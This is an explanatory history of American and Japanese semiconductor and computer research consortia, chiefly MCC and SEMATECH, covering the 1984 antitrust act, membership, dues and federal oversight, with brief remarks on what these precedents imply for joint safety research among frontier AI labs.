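# SEMATECH, MCC and other industry research consortia as precedents for AI labs

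## Why American chip and computer rivals began doing research together

A research consortium is an organization that several companies, often competitors, fund and govern to do research they will share. American computer and chip makers set up three well-known ones: the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) and the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in 1982, and SEMATECH (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology) in 1987. Members kept competing for customers. They pooled part of their research mainly because Japan's government had funded joint research among its electronics companies, and those companies were taking over the world market for memory chips.

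### What rivals will and will not share

American economists had mostly written about cooperation among competitors as a danger. Samuels (1987) noted in *Research Collaboration in Japan* that a standard 1970 textbook on industry did not mention "collaboration". Its index instead listed "collusion", with cross-references to cartels and price-fixing. The objections to cooperation were serious. A company that shares an invention earns less from it and so has less reason to fund it. Researchers who answer to several companies lose time to coordination. An industry that pools its research may try fewer approaches, and companies that cooperate on research may go on to restrict competition in the market.

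The argument for joint research starts from spillover, the benefit that one company's research gives to others that did not pay for it. *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre 1987), a Congressional Budget Office study, explained how spillover distorted chip research. Companies routinely took their competitors' chips apart and copied them. Rivals could copy a better manufacturing method even more easily than a radically new chip with a proprietary design, so American companies tended to invest in new designs and neglect manufacturing. A consortium can correct this if all the companies that stand to benefit pay.

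Companies can also gain simply by pooling results, so that they need not all pay for the same experiment. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, call this information sharing and distinguish it from coordination, in which companies set their research spending jointly because they know that each one's work helps the others. Sharing can save money even where a company could have kept its results entirely to itself.

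Precompetitive research is work whose results rivals are willing to share because they expect to compete on something else. Samuels broadly accepts the usual assumption that such work is far from any product, but cites a 1972 study of British research associations which found that companies were least keen on joint work at both extremes. They worried about competitors when the work was close to a product, and saw no use for the results when it was most basic. The boundary also moves over time. In electronics, knowledge that gives one company an advantage can become common property within a few years, so members have to keep agreeing on which research to share.

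The appeal of cooperation also depends on who is cooperating. Horizontal cooperation is joint work among competitors, such as two makers of memory chips. Vertical cooperation is joint work between companies and their suppliers or customers, such as a chip maker and an equipment supplier (a company that makes the machines and materials used to manufacture chips). Samuels expected horizontal cooperation to become less attractive as research moves towards application, because the partners will soon be competing in the market, and vertical cooperation to become more attractive, because each partner contributes something the other lacks. A single consortium can combine the two. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) describes consortia whose members are direct competitors but whose projects concern the reliability and compatibility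 of suppliers' machines.

Companies also join for different reasons depending on whether they are ahead or behind. Those behind can use a consortium to spread knowledge that already exists elsewhere. Leaders need this less, and Samuels expected them to join when the next advance was too large for any of them to make quickly enough alone. The Japanese programmes that impressed American executives included both kinds.

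### The VLSI Project

Japan's VLSI Project, which ran for four years from 1976, was meant to protect the country's computer makers. VLSI, or very large scale integration, means putting a very large number of electronic components on one chip. The Japanese government had fully opened the market to imported chips in 1974 under pressure from Washington, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. IBM was also preparing a new generation of computers. Sigurdson (2004) writes in *VLSI Revisited* that Japan started the project to match those machines, which is why it had only five core companies: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. They were the Japanese makers of general-purpose computers, although Toshiba had already stopped making them. Sharp and Matsushita, which used chips in consumer goods, did not take part.

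The sponsor was the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). Its successor, METI, puts total spending at about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion, or roughly 40%. Sigurdson puts the government's contribution at 30 billion yen and the companies' at the same amount, so by either account the companies paid at least half. The spending was substantial for its time, equal in the early years to 3 or 4% of the Japanese companies' chip sales. Sigurdson cites an estimate that between a quarter and a third of the money went to the United States to buy the most advanced equipment then available.

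The best-known part of the project was a joint laboratory in space rented from NEC, where about 100 researchers from the five companies and a government laboratory worked together. The organisers gave it a separate entrance and dining room so that NEC would gain nothing from having the others' researchers on its premises. In the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, the laboratory's director, Yasuo Tarui, attributes much of its success to a rule that it work only on "fundamental and common problems". These were chiefly how to make circuit features smaller and how to improve silicon crystals. The laboratory left out design methods close to the companies' products.

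The equipment suppliers Canon and Nikon were paid for machines and services, but they received no share in the research results and took no part in the project's internal discussions. Even so, some of the largest benefits came through equipment. *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura, 2009) explains that the task suited a consortium well because the members could concentrate on the lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto silicon, without working out how each manufacturing step affected the next. The growing market was then for dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the standard memory chip. Its production cost depended heavily on lithography, and the lithography machine almost alone determined how small the pattern could be. Later Japanese consortia had to deal with materials, machines and chip structure all at once, which Fujimura considers the largest difference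 between them and the VLSI Project.

Many of the researchers hoped for a second stage, but it never came, partly because American trade officials attacked the subsidy as unfair. The technical case had also weakened, because the planners had expected electron beams to replace light in lithography during the 1980s, but engineers kept improving the optical machines.

### The Fifth Generation project

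In 1982 MITI started a more speculative programme, the Fifth Generation Computer Project, to produce a new kind of computer by about 1991. The computer was meant to do "knowledge processing", using many processors in parallel to draw conclusions from stored facts and rules, whereas existing machines mainly calculated and stored data. A new research body, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), led the work.

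The Fifth Generation project aimed at machines that nobody sold, whereas the VLSI Project had helped companies catch up in a technology they already sold. It therefore looked like an attempt to leap past the Americans in computing as a whole. It alarmed Europeans as well, and Samuels notes that Britain modelled its Alvey programme of cooperative computer research directly on it.

### What Americans believed, and what historians changed

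Alarm about Japanese chip companies predated both the Fifth Generation project and the worst of the market losses. Gresser (1980), in a study printed for Congress, recalled that his work began in an atmosphere of crisis, just after *Fortune* magazine published a 1978 article about Japanese spies in Silicon Valley. By 1987 the American chip industry had settled on an explanation for its losses. As Webre summarised it, Japan's government had "targeted" the industry, kept American chips out once Japanese equivalents existed, and provided seed money for joint research through the VLSI Project. The large Japanese electronics groups could also cover losses on chips with profits from other goods.

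Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) found that many Americans saw the contest in Cold War terms, although there was little evidence that foreign competitors had set out to destroy the American industry. Later work also rejected the idea that Japan's ministry and companies acted as one. Flamm and Wang cite Martin Fransman's *The Market and Beyond* as the revisionist assessment of the VLSI Project. Its chapter on the later programme, "The Fifth Generation Computer Project, 1982–1991" (Fransman 1990), describes the electronics companies' initial opposition to the ministry's plan and a dispute over the choice of programming language. The eventual settlement strictly divided the work between ICOT, which did the generic research, and the companies, which were each responsible for turning it into products.

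Sigurdson reports that some people inside the Japanese companies thought the VLSI Project had helped only the equipment makers. In their view, the companies' business departments had taken little interest, and the companies had joined largely because they wouldn't turn down money they were offered. He disagrees and regards the project as a tremendous boost to Japan's industry. METI also credits it with a rise in Japan's share of the world chip market from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988, but this before-and-after comparison cannot separate the project's effect from that of everything else the companies were doing.

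From 1970 to 1985, Japanese chip companies put about 35% of their sales into plant and equipment, compared with about 20% for American companies that sold chips on the open market, according to the Defense Science Board (1987), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense. The Japanese companies also spent a larger share of their sales on research, about 13% against 10%. Public money does not easily explain the gap, since by Webre's account US federal agencies spent far more on chip research than the Japanese government did. But the two governments funded research for different purposes, and most of the American money went to military uses or to materials with distant commercial prospects.

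In the revised history, the VLSI Project's achievement was real but narrower. Rival companies worked together for four years on a technical problem they shared, then spent heavily of their own money to use the results in their own factories. American executives who credited a general Japanese gift for cooperation were copying a project that had depended a good deal on the choice of problem.

### The American decline in figures

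American chipmakers did lose market share, even if the explanation for it is doubtful. Official estimates differ mainly in whether they count only "merchant" producers, which sold chips to others, or also "captive" producers such as IBM, which made chips for their own computers.

| What is counted | Source | American share | Japanese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, merchant producers only | Defense Science Board | nearly 60% in 1975; under 45% in 1986 | 20% in 1975; slightly over 45% in 1986 |
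| Chips, merchant and captive | Defense Science Board | 67% in 1975; 50% in 1986 | 25% in 1975; 39% in 1986 |
| Chips, merchant and captive | Webre | about 75% in 1975; 55% in 1986 | 15% in 1975; 40% in 1986 |
| Chip-making equipment | Defense Science Board | over 90% in the early 1970s; under 50% in 1986 | not given |
| Chip-making equipment | Webre | about 55% in 1986 | about one third in 1986 |

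The trend continued after 1986. By 1989 Japan had 53% of the world chip market and the United States 37%, according to Sigurdson. American equipment suppliers also lost ground. Until the early 1980s one American company, GCA, held around 90% of the market for wafer steppers, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon section by section. Nikon entered that market in 1980 and Canon in 1983. By 1989, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1990), four of the world's top five equipment suppliers were Japanese.

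Memory chips worried people most. The Defense Science Board calculated that American merchant producers had gone from nearly the whole DRAM market to less than 5% of it in little more than a decade. DRAM also mattered because companies made it in enormous volume and learned from it how to manufacture other chips. Webre was less gloomy because American companies still led in microprocessors, where a huge stock of existing software protected them, and because they could also learn from making other memory chips. He calculated that a worldwide slump caused about two thirds of the drop in American production between 1984 and 1985, and that competitors' gains caused the rest.

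In February 1987, the Board warned that the chip industry's commercial problem was also a military one. It argued that American forces relied on better technology to offset the Soviet Union's larger numbers, and that this technology depended on electronics, which depended on chips. Leadership in chips required high-volume production, which only the commercial market could support. The Department of Defense could not rescue the industry by buying more chips, because it accounted for less than a tenth of the world market by value. If commercial production went abroad, the Board concluded, American weapons would soon depend on foreign suppliers for their most advanced parts.

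The members of the Board's task force admired the Japanese practice of cooperating on basic technology and competing on products, and their main recommendation was an American version of it. They did not put the blame mainly on Japan, an explanation their chairman, Norman Augustine, called a gross oversimplification.

### SRC, MCC and SEMATECH

By then American companies had made two attempts at joint research. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade body, set up the SRC in 1982 to fund research at universities. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, counts it among the industry's first large cooperative efforts. Because professors and students did the research, member companies could support long-term science and the training of future engineers without opening their own laboratories to one another.

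MCC, founded later the same year, required more of its member companies. William Norris, the head of the computer maker Control Data, had proposed that companies pool their long-range research, and the Fifth Generation project made the idea more urgent. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, became MCC's first president, and in 1983 the company chose Austin, Texas, as its home. Its early work covered software engineering, computer-aided design, chip packaging and new computer architectures, including artificial intelligence. An interview with Inman, *Cooperation is key*, describes a consortium of thirteen companies that paid for projects in return for a three-year head start on using the results. MCC took no government money for many years. A 1984 law reduced the antitrust risk of such ventures.

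The industry's immediate weakness was in its factories, which neither body was meant to fix. Chip makers had tried to organise their own joint work in the early 1980s, called Operation Leapfrog, but Webre records that it had trouble holding together. The push for something larger came in late 1986 and early 1987. Tech Monitor, a trade news outlet, reported that IBM was leading the drive for a chip-making cooperative, and presented this as a sign of how serious the crisis was, since IBM seldom lobbied for anyone but itself.

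The Defense Science Board proposed a manufacturing institute with about $250 million of starting capital from its industrial members and about $200 million a year from the Department of Defense for five years. Member companies would lend the institute employees, called assignees, for a fixed period, and the assignees would then take what they had learned back to their own factories. The institute would focus on a future DRAM with 64 million bits of storage, and would have to sell limited numbers of its chips to prove that it could make them cheaply.

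The Semiconductor Industry Association, with the Defense Department's support, organised a more cautious consortium. As Webre described the plan in September 1987, SEMATECH would research manufacturing methods, test them on a pilot production line, and adapt the successful ones for many kinds of chip. It would leave full-scale production to its members. The planners modelled it on the VLSI Project but gave it shorter-term goals than MCC's, focusing on improving current practice. Its planned budget of $250 million a year would have raised American spending on research into commercial chip manufacturing by about a third.

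SEMATECH began in 1987 with 13 charter members and had 14 by 1988, when it started operating in Austin. The members included both companies that sold chips to others and companies that made chips chiefly for their own machines. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) stated the goal as world leadership in chip manufacturing technology by 1993, on a budget of roughly $200 million a year. The members were to pay half, and federal, state and local governments would pay the rest, most of it in proportion to what the members paid.

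Frontier AI labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, compete for the same customers and face many of the same safety and security problems. Governments increasingly treat their technology as a matter of national security. Anyone proposing joint research among these labs can look to the chip and computer consortia for evidence of what competitors will share, who will pay and how long the arrangement is likely to last.

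## Making joint research legally safe: MCC and the 1984 Act

Rival companies need to know whether they could be taken to court over joint research before they agree on who will pay for it. In 1982, MCC's founders could not be sure, because they were planning cooperation among makers of competing computers and chips, and American courts had long been suspicious of agreements among competitors.

### The risk that MCC's founders saw

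The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, bans contracts "in restraint of trade". Since almost any contract restrains trade, the Supreme Court reads this as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal "per se", which means companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

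Joint research had fared well under this law, but few cases had tested it. Wright (1986), in *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, found that the rule of reason was the prevailing test and that no court had held joint research and development to be an antitrust violation. The Supreme Court had, however, held several joint ventures among competitors illegal per se. Those ventures had been used for purposes such as fixing prices or dividing markets, but the Court had never overruled the decisions, and some of the language in them was broad enough to worry a cautious lawyer.

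Wright's best example of how a court might examine joint research is *Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1979. Kodak had worked with Sylvania, and then with General Electric, on new camera flashes, on condition that neither company tell other camera makers about its invention. Berkey, a competitor of Kodak, argued that this secrecy stopped others from making cameras to fit the new flashes. The court accepted that joint development could help competition and declined to call it illegal per se, but it found enough evidence of a violation because General Electric had kept its flash off the market for two years to suit Kodak. The court's test depended on facts that companies would struggle to establish in advance, such as the partners' market shares and whether either would have done the work alone.

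A company that guessed wrong could have to pay treble damages, which are three times the loss of a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case. In January 1983 Joseph Alioto, a prominent plaintiffs' lawyer, wrote to the chairmen of MCC's shareholder companies, threatening to sue. MCC's founders told Congress that fear of liability had made many companies hesitate to join. The criminal penalties for violating the Sherman Act, which included up to three years in prison, seem to have mattered less. William Baxter, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, testified that no lawyer would seriously suggest they had deterred genuine joint research.

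### Was MCC illegal before 1984?

American law did not prohibit joint research ventures before 1984, although some accounts of MCC say it did. MCC was operating openly in 1983, with a well-known president who testified before Congress. The general counsel of the National Science Foundation identified 21 earlier ventures, formed between 1977 and 1979, that did joint research without joint production or marketing. The Justice Department had never challenged a venture that confined itself to research and imposed no side restrictions on its members.

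The Department's 1980 guide had concluded that companies could do much joint research without breaking the law, and that basic research in an industry with many competitors was the safest kind. In November 1983 a Department official repeated this reassurance in a speech to patent lawyers. *The National Productivity and Innovation Act of 1983* (Andewelt, 1983) described the case law on joint research as sparse but not hostile, and added that uncertainty had apparently still discouraged some companies from forming useful ventures.

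A company could ask the Department of Justice for a business review of its plan, in which the Department states whether it intends to sue. The Department's explanation of the procedure cites a 1962 court decision that a "present intention" not to act does not give a company immunity in the future. It adds that the Antitrust Division had never brought a criminal case after giving such a statement, provided the company had disclosed everything. A review therefore offered valuable reassurance about government action, but it did not bind private plaintiffs, and the threat to MCC's members had come from a private law firm.

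### The campaign for a new law

Congress considered ten bills on joint research in the eighteen months from January 1983. MCC's founders and its president, Admiral Inman, were among the most vocal supporters of a new law and appeared at nearly every hearing. Members of Congress were receptive because they worried about Japanese competition and believed that American antitrust law was stricter than that of the country's main trading partners. Japan's MITI, for instance, could approve a research venture and exempt its members from Japanese antimonopoly law.

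The evidence that antitrust law was blocking research was weaker than the rhetoric suggested. An assistant secretary of commerce testified that no major company's lawyer would let its chief executive risk treble damages and criminal penalties for a joint research programme, although MCC's members had already taken that risk. Justice Department officials said that uncertainty was inhibiting joint ventures but could not name one that it had prevented. Joseph Brodley, a law professor, argued that executives avoided joint ventures because they were hard to manage. Fear of antitrust liability made it harder for MCC to recruit members but did not stop the consortium from forming.

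Wright says that law professors who thought the existing law was permissive enough were "essentially ignored". Industry hardly objected. The House passed its bill 417 to 0, and the Senate passed a similar one 97 to 0. President Reagan signed the final version on October 11, 1984.

Supporters had disagreed about how much protection to give. Some bills would have had the government certify each venture, and others would have granted immunity to ventures that met a new legal standard. The Reagan administration opposed both. Andewelt explained that certification would have required an expensive regulatory process, and that immunity might have sheltered harmful ventures because the proposed standards were less effective than existing antitrust law at distinguishing good ventures from bad. The administration preferred to leave the decisions to the courts and reduce what a defendant could lose.

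### How a venture notifies the government

Under the *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, notification is voluntary. A venture that wants the protection takes these steps:

1. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a member acting for the venture files a notification with both the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. It names the members and describes the venture's nature and objectives.
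2. Within 30 days, one of the two agencies publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, with the members' names and a general description of the planned work. The members see the notice beforehand and can withdraw their filing, in which case they lose the protection.
3. The protection begins when the notice appears, or after 30 days if the agencies miss their deadline.
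4. The venture reports any change in membership within 90 days. It also files again if it wants to cover new activities.

Members don't have to describe individual projects, and the law exempts anything else they submit from public-records requests. But their description must be meaningful. Wright notes that Congress's conference report explaining the final text rejected "research and development to promote the mutual interests of the parties" as too vague. The agencies do not approve the venture, and if someone later sues, the court decides whether the notification covered the conduct in question.

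If a consortium misses the deadline for reporting a change of membership, every member loses the protection, so the consortium has to keep its filings current for as long as it exists. Ventures that predated the Act had 90 days from its enactment to file. MCC filed on December 21, 1984, and the government published the notice on January 17, 1985, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1996). The 1996 notice also lists Olin and Teledyne among the companies that had left MCC. MCC reported further changes in December 1996, twelve years after its first filing, according to another Department of Justice notice.

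### What the venture gains

Only one of the Act's three benefits, the limit on damages, requires notification. The other two apply to any venture that meets the Act's definition of joint research.

Under the 1984 Act, a court may not treat a joint research agreement as illegal per se. It must apply the rule of reason, which means considering the agreement's effects on competition, including competition in research. This holds under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The Act also lets a plaintiff who wins recover its costs and a reasonable attorney's fee, while a defendant who wins recovers them only if the suit was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. The House had first voted to award fees routinely to whichever side won, but Congress dropped this because it did not want to discourage honest plaintiffs.

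Suppose that an equipment supplier proves that a consortium's illegal conduct cost it $10 million:

| The consortium's position | What the supplier recovers, besides legal costs |
|---|---|
| It did not notify | $30 million |
| It notified, and the notification covers the conduct | $10 million plus interest |
| It notified, but the conduct falls outside the notification | $30 million |

The interest normally runs from the earliest injury the supplier can prove until the judgment. At an assumed rate of 8% a year, five years of simple interest would add $4 million, so notification would reduce the award against a losing consortium from $30 million to $14 million.

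The Act gives notified members no antitrust immunity. The government can still sue them, a private plaintiff can recover its full loss, and a court can find their agreement illegal. Flamm and Wang call the Act a "partial antitrust exemption", which is misleading for anyone planning a venture.

### What counts as joint research

The Act defines joint research broadly, to include theoretical work, experiments, the testing of engineering techniques, the exchange of research information, and the experimental production of prototypes, materials and processes. It also lets members run shared laboratories, keep results secret, and patent and license them. SEMATECH's later plan, which included a pilot production line, seems to fit this definition, but the Defense Science Board's proposal for an institute that would sell chips would have been harder to fit.

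Congress excluded three kinds of conduct from the definition:

- Competitors may not exchange information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution unless the research reasonably requires it.
- They may not make agreements about producing or marketing products. They may, however, agree on how to market the venture's own patents and trade secrets.
- They may not restrict one another's other research, or the use of inventions made outside the venture, unless they reasonably need to do so to prevent someone from misappropriating the venture's secrets or results.

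An excluded agreement may still be legal, because a court might apply the rule of reason under older case law. But the Act does not guarantee the members that test, and they face treble damages if they lose in court.

Members can organise a venture to keep research discussions from turning to prices. Wright describes a $6 million research venture among makers of centrifugal pumps, which the Justice Department cleared in 1985. An independent contractor was to run it. The supervising board consisted of people with no responsibility for pricing or marketing at their own companies, who were to keep records of all meetings and telephone calls.

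In 1993 Congress extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. In 2004 Congress extended it to bodies that develop technical standards.

### How many competitors may join

Critics usually object that companies that pool their research try fewer approaches and have less incentive to invent. These objections grow stronger as a venture includes more of its industry. Baxter testified that a venture with 15 to 20% of the relevant research market was unlikely to harm competition. The conference report suggested that a venture would rarely be too large if four or five others of the same size could still form.

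Neither figure is a legal limit. The research market includes companies that could start comparable work, as well as those already doing it. The conference report also accepted that even an industry-wide venture could be lawful if only one that large could do the work efficiently, but in that case leaving out a competitor might be anticompetitive. There are few frontier AI labs, so a consortium that included most of them could easily exceed Baxter's range. Its founders would need to show why the research required so many labs, and would probably need a good reason for turning away any lab that wanted to join.

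### How companies used the Act

Companies in many industries, including cars, aerospace and telecommunications, had registered over 575 ventures under the Act by the end of 1995, according to Ham and colleagues. That is about 50 a year, compared with the roughly seven a year that the National Science Foundation's counsel identified for the late 1970s.

The comparison exaggerates the Act's effect. Before 1984 researchers had to find joint ventures themselves, whereas afterwards companies had a reason to report them. Some of the registered ventures, including MCC, already existed, and others might have formed anyway as foreign competition grew and research became more expensive. The count also treats a small project the same as a consortium with its own laboratories, and leaves out ventures whose members chose not to register. It is good evidence that hundreds of groups of companies thought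 the protection worth a short public filing, but not of how much additional research they did or whether their ventures succeeded.

### Agreements to hold products back

Congress wrote the Act to speed up research, and courts had treated companies harshly for cooperating to delay it. The clearest warning was the case against the major American carmakers, which had a joint programme in the 1960s to develop pollution controls. The government alleged that they had an incentive to delay, because the devices would raise their costs without attracting more buyers and the programme had no deadline. In 1969 the companies accepted a court order prohibiting them from conspiring to delay or obstruct the devices' development and installation.

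A good motive may not make such an agreement legal, because courts applying the rule of reason look mainly at effects on competition. Wright points out that in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a public-safety argument from professional engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves.

The Act therefore protects AI labs much better when they study a danger together than when they agree on what to do about it. Joint experiments on how to detect dangerous behaviour in a model would fit the Act's definition of research. If the labs agreed to delay releasing their models, or to stop a line of research, they would be restricting one another's products or other research, which Congress excluded. Notifying the government would not change that. The distinction matters to the AI companies that requested an antitrust exemption in 2026 and faced a lawsuit the same year. If the labs are to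 agree on how to act on their findings, they will need a legal basis beyond the 1984 Act.

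## Deciding who joins, who pays and who controls

The 1984 Act let companies organise joint ventures as they liked, and MCC and SEMATECH made nearly opposite choices. MCC's members bought shares in a company and then paid for the research they wanted. SEMATECH charged each member according to the size of its chip business and offered them all the same programme. Motorola, Digital Equipment and Advanced Micro Devices belonged to both.

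| | MCC | SEMATECH |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | For-profit company owned by its members | Non-profit corporation that could not sell chips |
| Members | American computer and chip companies, without IBM | US-owned chip makers and users, including IBM |
| Payment | Entry fee, plus a charge for each chosen programme | 1% of chip revenue a year, with a minimum and a maximum |
| Federal money at the start | None | Up to $100 million a year |
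| Board | Member companies | Member companies and one representative of the equipment suppliers |
| Leaving | Members could cut back on programmes | Two years' notice |

### Paying by programme at MCC

Each founding company paid a one-time fee of $500,000 for its shares in MCC, according to a Texas Monthly history of the consortium. MCC briefly raised the fee to $1 million and later cut it to $250,000, where it stood in the mid-1990s. The fee made a company a part-owner but did not cover any research, so members paid extra to subscribe to particular programmes. Companies that invested in a programme received a three-year lead in using its results, according to *Cooperation is key*. Other companies could become associates for $25,000 a year, which bought them limited information about MCC's work.

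Paying by programme made it easier for MCC to recruit members. The founders' businesses ranged from chips to large computers, and a company could join without funding research it had no use for. The founders were also very reluctant to share information with one another, and companies that had not paid for a programme could not use its results straight away.

But the rule also split the membership, so in practice MCC was closer to several small consortia under shared management than to a single large one. Companies that had chosen different programmes were co-owners of MCC but had no early claim on each other's results, and each had a reason to favour its own programme when the board discussed MCC's future.

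Small groups of payers are also fragile. Suppose five companies split the cost of a $10 million programme equally, at $2 million each. If one leaves, the other four must each pay $2.5 million, or 25% more, unless they accept a smaller programme. If fourteen companies split the same cost, one departure would raise the others' bills by about 8%.

Within a few years, some of MCC's founding members had dropped out and others had reduced their participation, as the market for large computers shrank and they had to cut their own costs. David Gibson, who co-wrote a book about MCC, told Texas Monthly that it was probably easier for a company to cut back on MCC than to lay off a colleague down the hallway. Honeywell, a founding member, stopped taking part in projects altogether. One of its vice presidents complained that the company had spent more than $16 million in the early years and got nothing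 for it. Members this unhappy might have left under any payment rule, but MCC's rule let them withdraw most of their money while keeping their shares.

To find more funders, MCC began in 1988 to let non-members take part in research projects alongside members. This gave companies less reason to buy shares. In 1993 MCC cut the associates' fee to $5,000 for small businesses and $2,500 for universities.

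MCC also never had IBM, the country's largest computer company, as a member. Tech Monitor's *America’s flagship pre-competitive research co-operative returns to its roots* describes the founders as most of the major American computer and chip companies except IBM. IBM did join SEMATECH, and contributed designs and manufacturing processes for memory chips as well as dues.

### SEMATECH's dues

SEMATECH became a non-profit Delaware corporation in August 1987, and its rules prohibited it from selling chips. The planners had considered making memory chips for sale. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992), a hostile account in a libertarian magazine, explains that the remaining American producers did not want a new competitor, and that IBM feared having to buy the chips if nobody else would. The prohibition reassured the members, but it also meant that SEMATECH could not support itself and would need their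 money every year.

Each SEMATECH member owed 1% of its annual chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million. According to Flamm and Wang, the original maximum was 15% of the members' share of the budget, which was $100 million, so no company had to pay more than $15 million. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reports that SEMATECH used the previous year's sales, or the value of chip purchases for members that made electronic equipment. Companies that mainly used chips could therefore join on similar terms to those that sold them.

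The rule works out as follows for companies of three sizes:

| Annual chip revenue | 1% of revenue | Dues | Dues as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million (the minimum) | 2% |
| $500 million | $5 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $4 billion | $40 million | $15 million (the maximum) | 0.375% |

The smallest of these companies pays more than five times the rate of the largest. Irwin and Klenow (1996) point out in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that the minimum placed a heavier burden on companies with sales below $100 million, and the maximum a lighter one on those above $1.5 billion. Actual spending could be higher than the rule suggests. Irwin and Klenow cite a press report that Intel was investing about $17 million a year in SEMATECH, which is above the maximum and may include costs other than dues.

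Fixing the dues in advance made sense because, as Irwin and Klenow argue, members who could choose what to pay would each pay next to nothing and rely on the others. The maximum of $15 million per company also kept SEMATECH from depending too heavily on its largest member, but it meant that SEMATECH needed at least seven members to raise $100 million. A consortium in an industry with only a few large companies would have to set a higher maximum or accept a smaller budget.

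The fourteen members had to pay an average of just over $7 million a year each. Because the government matched their payments, each member could use the results of a programme costing $200 million a year. In Irwin and Klenow's model, this gave companies a strong incentive to join. If fourteen equal members each pay a dollar and the government doubles the total, each company has access to $28 of research. A company gains from joining if a dollar of SEMATECH's research is worth more to it than about 3.6 cents of its own research. This value can differ between companies in the model, and Irwin and Klenow suggest that it may have been higher for large members, which could have had more control over the research.

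SEMATECH's members also committed for longer than MCC's members did to its programmes. Each company signed a participation agreement to support SEMATECH at full funding levels for its first four years and to give two years' notice before leaving. A member paying the maximum would owe another $30 million after giving notice, if its dues did not change. SEMATECH's managers could plan equipment purchases and multi-year projects knowing that most of the private money would arrive. The agreement could delay a departure but not prevent one, and three companies had left by 1993.

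### Government money and government control

MCC at first took no government money for its research, but it did accept public help with its premises. The University of Texas provided twenty acres and, with private contractors, a $22 million building, which MCC rented for $1 a year. Later, when members were paying less, MCC began competing for government contracts. By the mid-1990s almost 40% of its budget came from government sources, including fees from agencies that had become associates, such as the National Security Agency.

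SEMATECH's founders asked for federal money from the start. They received matching funds, which the government paid in proportion to what the members paid. The Department of Defense supplied the money, although the research was commercial. Officials told GAO that national security was the easiest justification for paying private companies to do research together, and that no other federal agency could afford $100 million a year.

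The terms appear in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. The department had to sign a memorandum of understanding with SEMATECH that included these conditions:

- Federal, state and local governments together could pay no more than half the cost of the research.
- All the members had to agree on a charter, and SEMATECH had to prepare an operating plan each year "in consultation with" the Secretary of Defense and an advisory council.
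- An independent auditor had to report each year on whether SEMATECH had spent the federal money for the agreed purposes.
- The department could use SEMATECH's technology as a member could, and pass it to contractors for military work, but could not transfer it to anyone for commercial use.

Under the law, the memorandum is also not a government contract, so the usual federal procurement rules did not apply. This mattered because defence contracts typically fix the work and its milestones in advance, and SEMATECH changed its main line of research within two years. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that a contract with goals fixed years ahead would very likely have broken up the consortium. Congress wanted companies to lead, and GAO found that Congress had deliberately limited the department's ability to change SEMATECH's research programme.

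The department still had influence, mainly because it could withhold the money. In April 1988 it handed supervision to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds advanced military technology. DARPA thought SEMATECH's first plan was too vague and kept too much work in-house. It signed the memorandum only after SEMATECH agreed to set clearer milestones and spend 20% of its budget on outside projects. After that, DARPA approved the yearly plans, and its programme manager sat on the board without a vote. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer told GAO that DARPA had improved the consortium's planning and had not pushed it towards military research. He had reason to stay on good terms with DARPA, but GAO also judged DARPA's supervision favourably in its own reviews.

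The advisory council was less useful. Congress created it in December 1987 to bring in the views of business leaders and senior officials, but it had still not met by November 1989, because the President had to appoint its seven industry members and the Defense Department had not sent him their names. A Commerce Department official wrote the council's 1989 report. SEMATECH therefore worked for almost two years without a body to which Congress had given an important role.

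Checking that the members had paid their half was easier. Before the government released each payment, SEMATECH's accountants had to certify what the companies had contributed. By July 1989 the members had paid about $143 million and DARPA $142 million. However, GAO found that at least two companies had included part of their contributions in requests for reimbursement. If a company recovered its contributions from the government through another programme, the actual public share would exceed half, so a matching rule has to define which payments count.

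Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced the panel discussion in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, doubted that the companies would have joined without the federal match. He believed federal participation created urgency and made most companies feel they could not risk being left out. David Mowery, an economist on the same panel, agreed that the government's commitment had helped to start the consortium, but said nobody had shown that it needed a grant for eight or nine years. A shorter grant or a long-term loan might have been enough.

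In 1995, SEMATECH organised international research on larger silicon wafers without government money. Early plans included a budget of up to $100 million a year, but Ham and colleagues report that the prospective members chose an 18-month project costing $26 million, or about $2 million each. This suggests that companies are more cautious when they have to pay the whole cost of something new. It doesn't prove that large consortia need a subsidy, because the wafer project had a much narrower purpose than SEMATECH, and SEMATECH's own members kept paying after their federal money ended.

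### Refusing NEC

SEMATECH accepted only US-owned companies. Its fourteen members had about 80% of American chip-making capacity, far more than the 15 to 20% that Baxter had considered safe. However, his figure was for a research market, which would also have included foreign companies.

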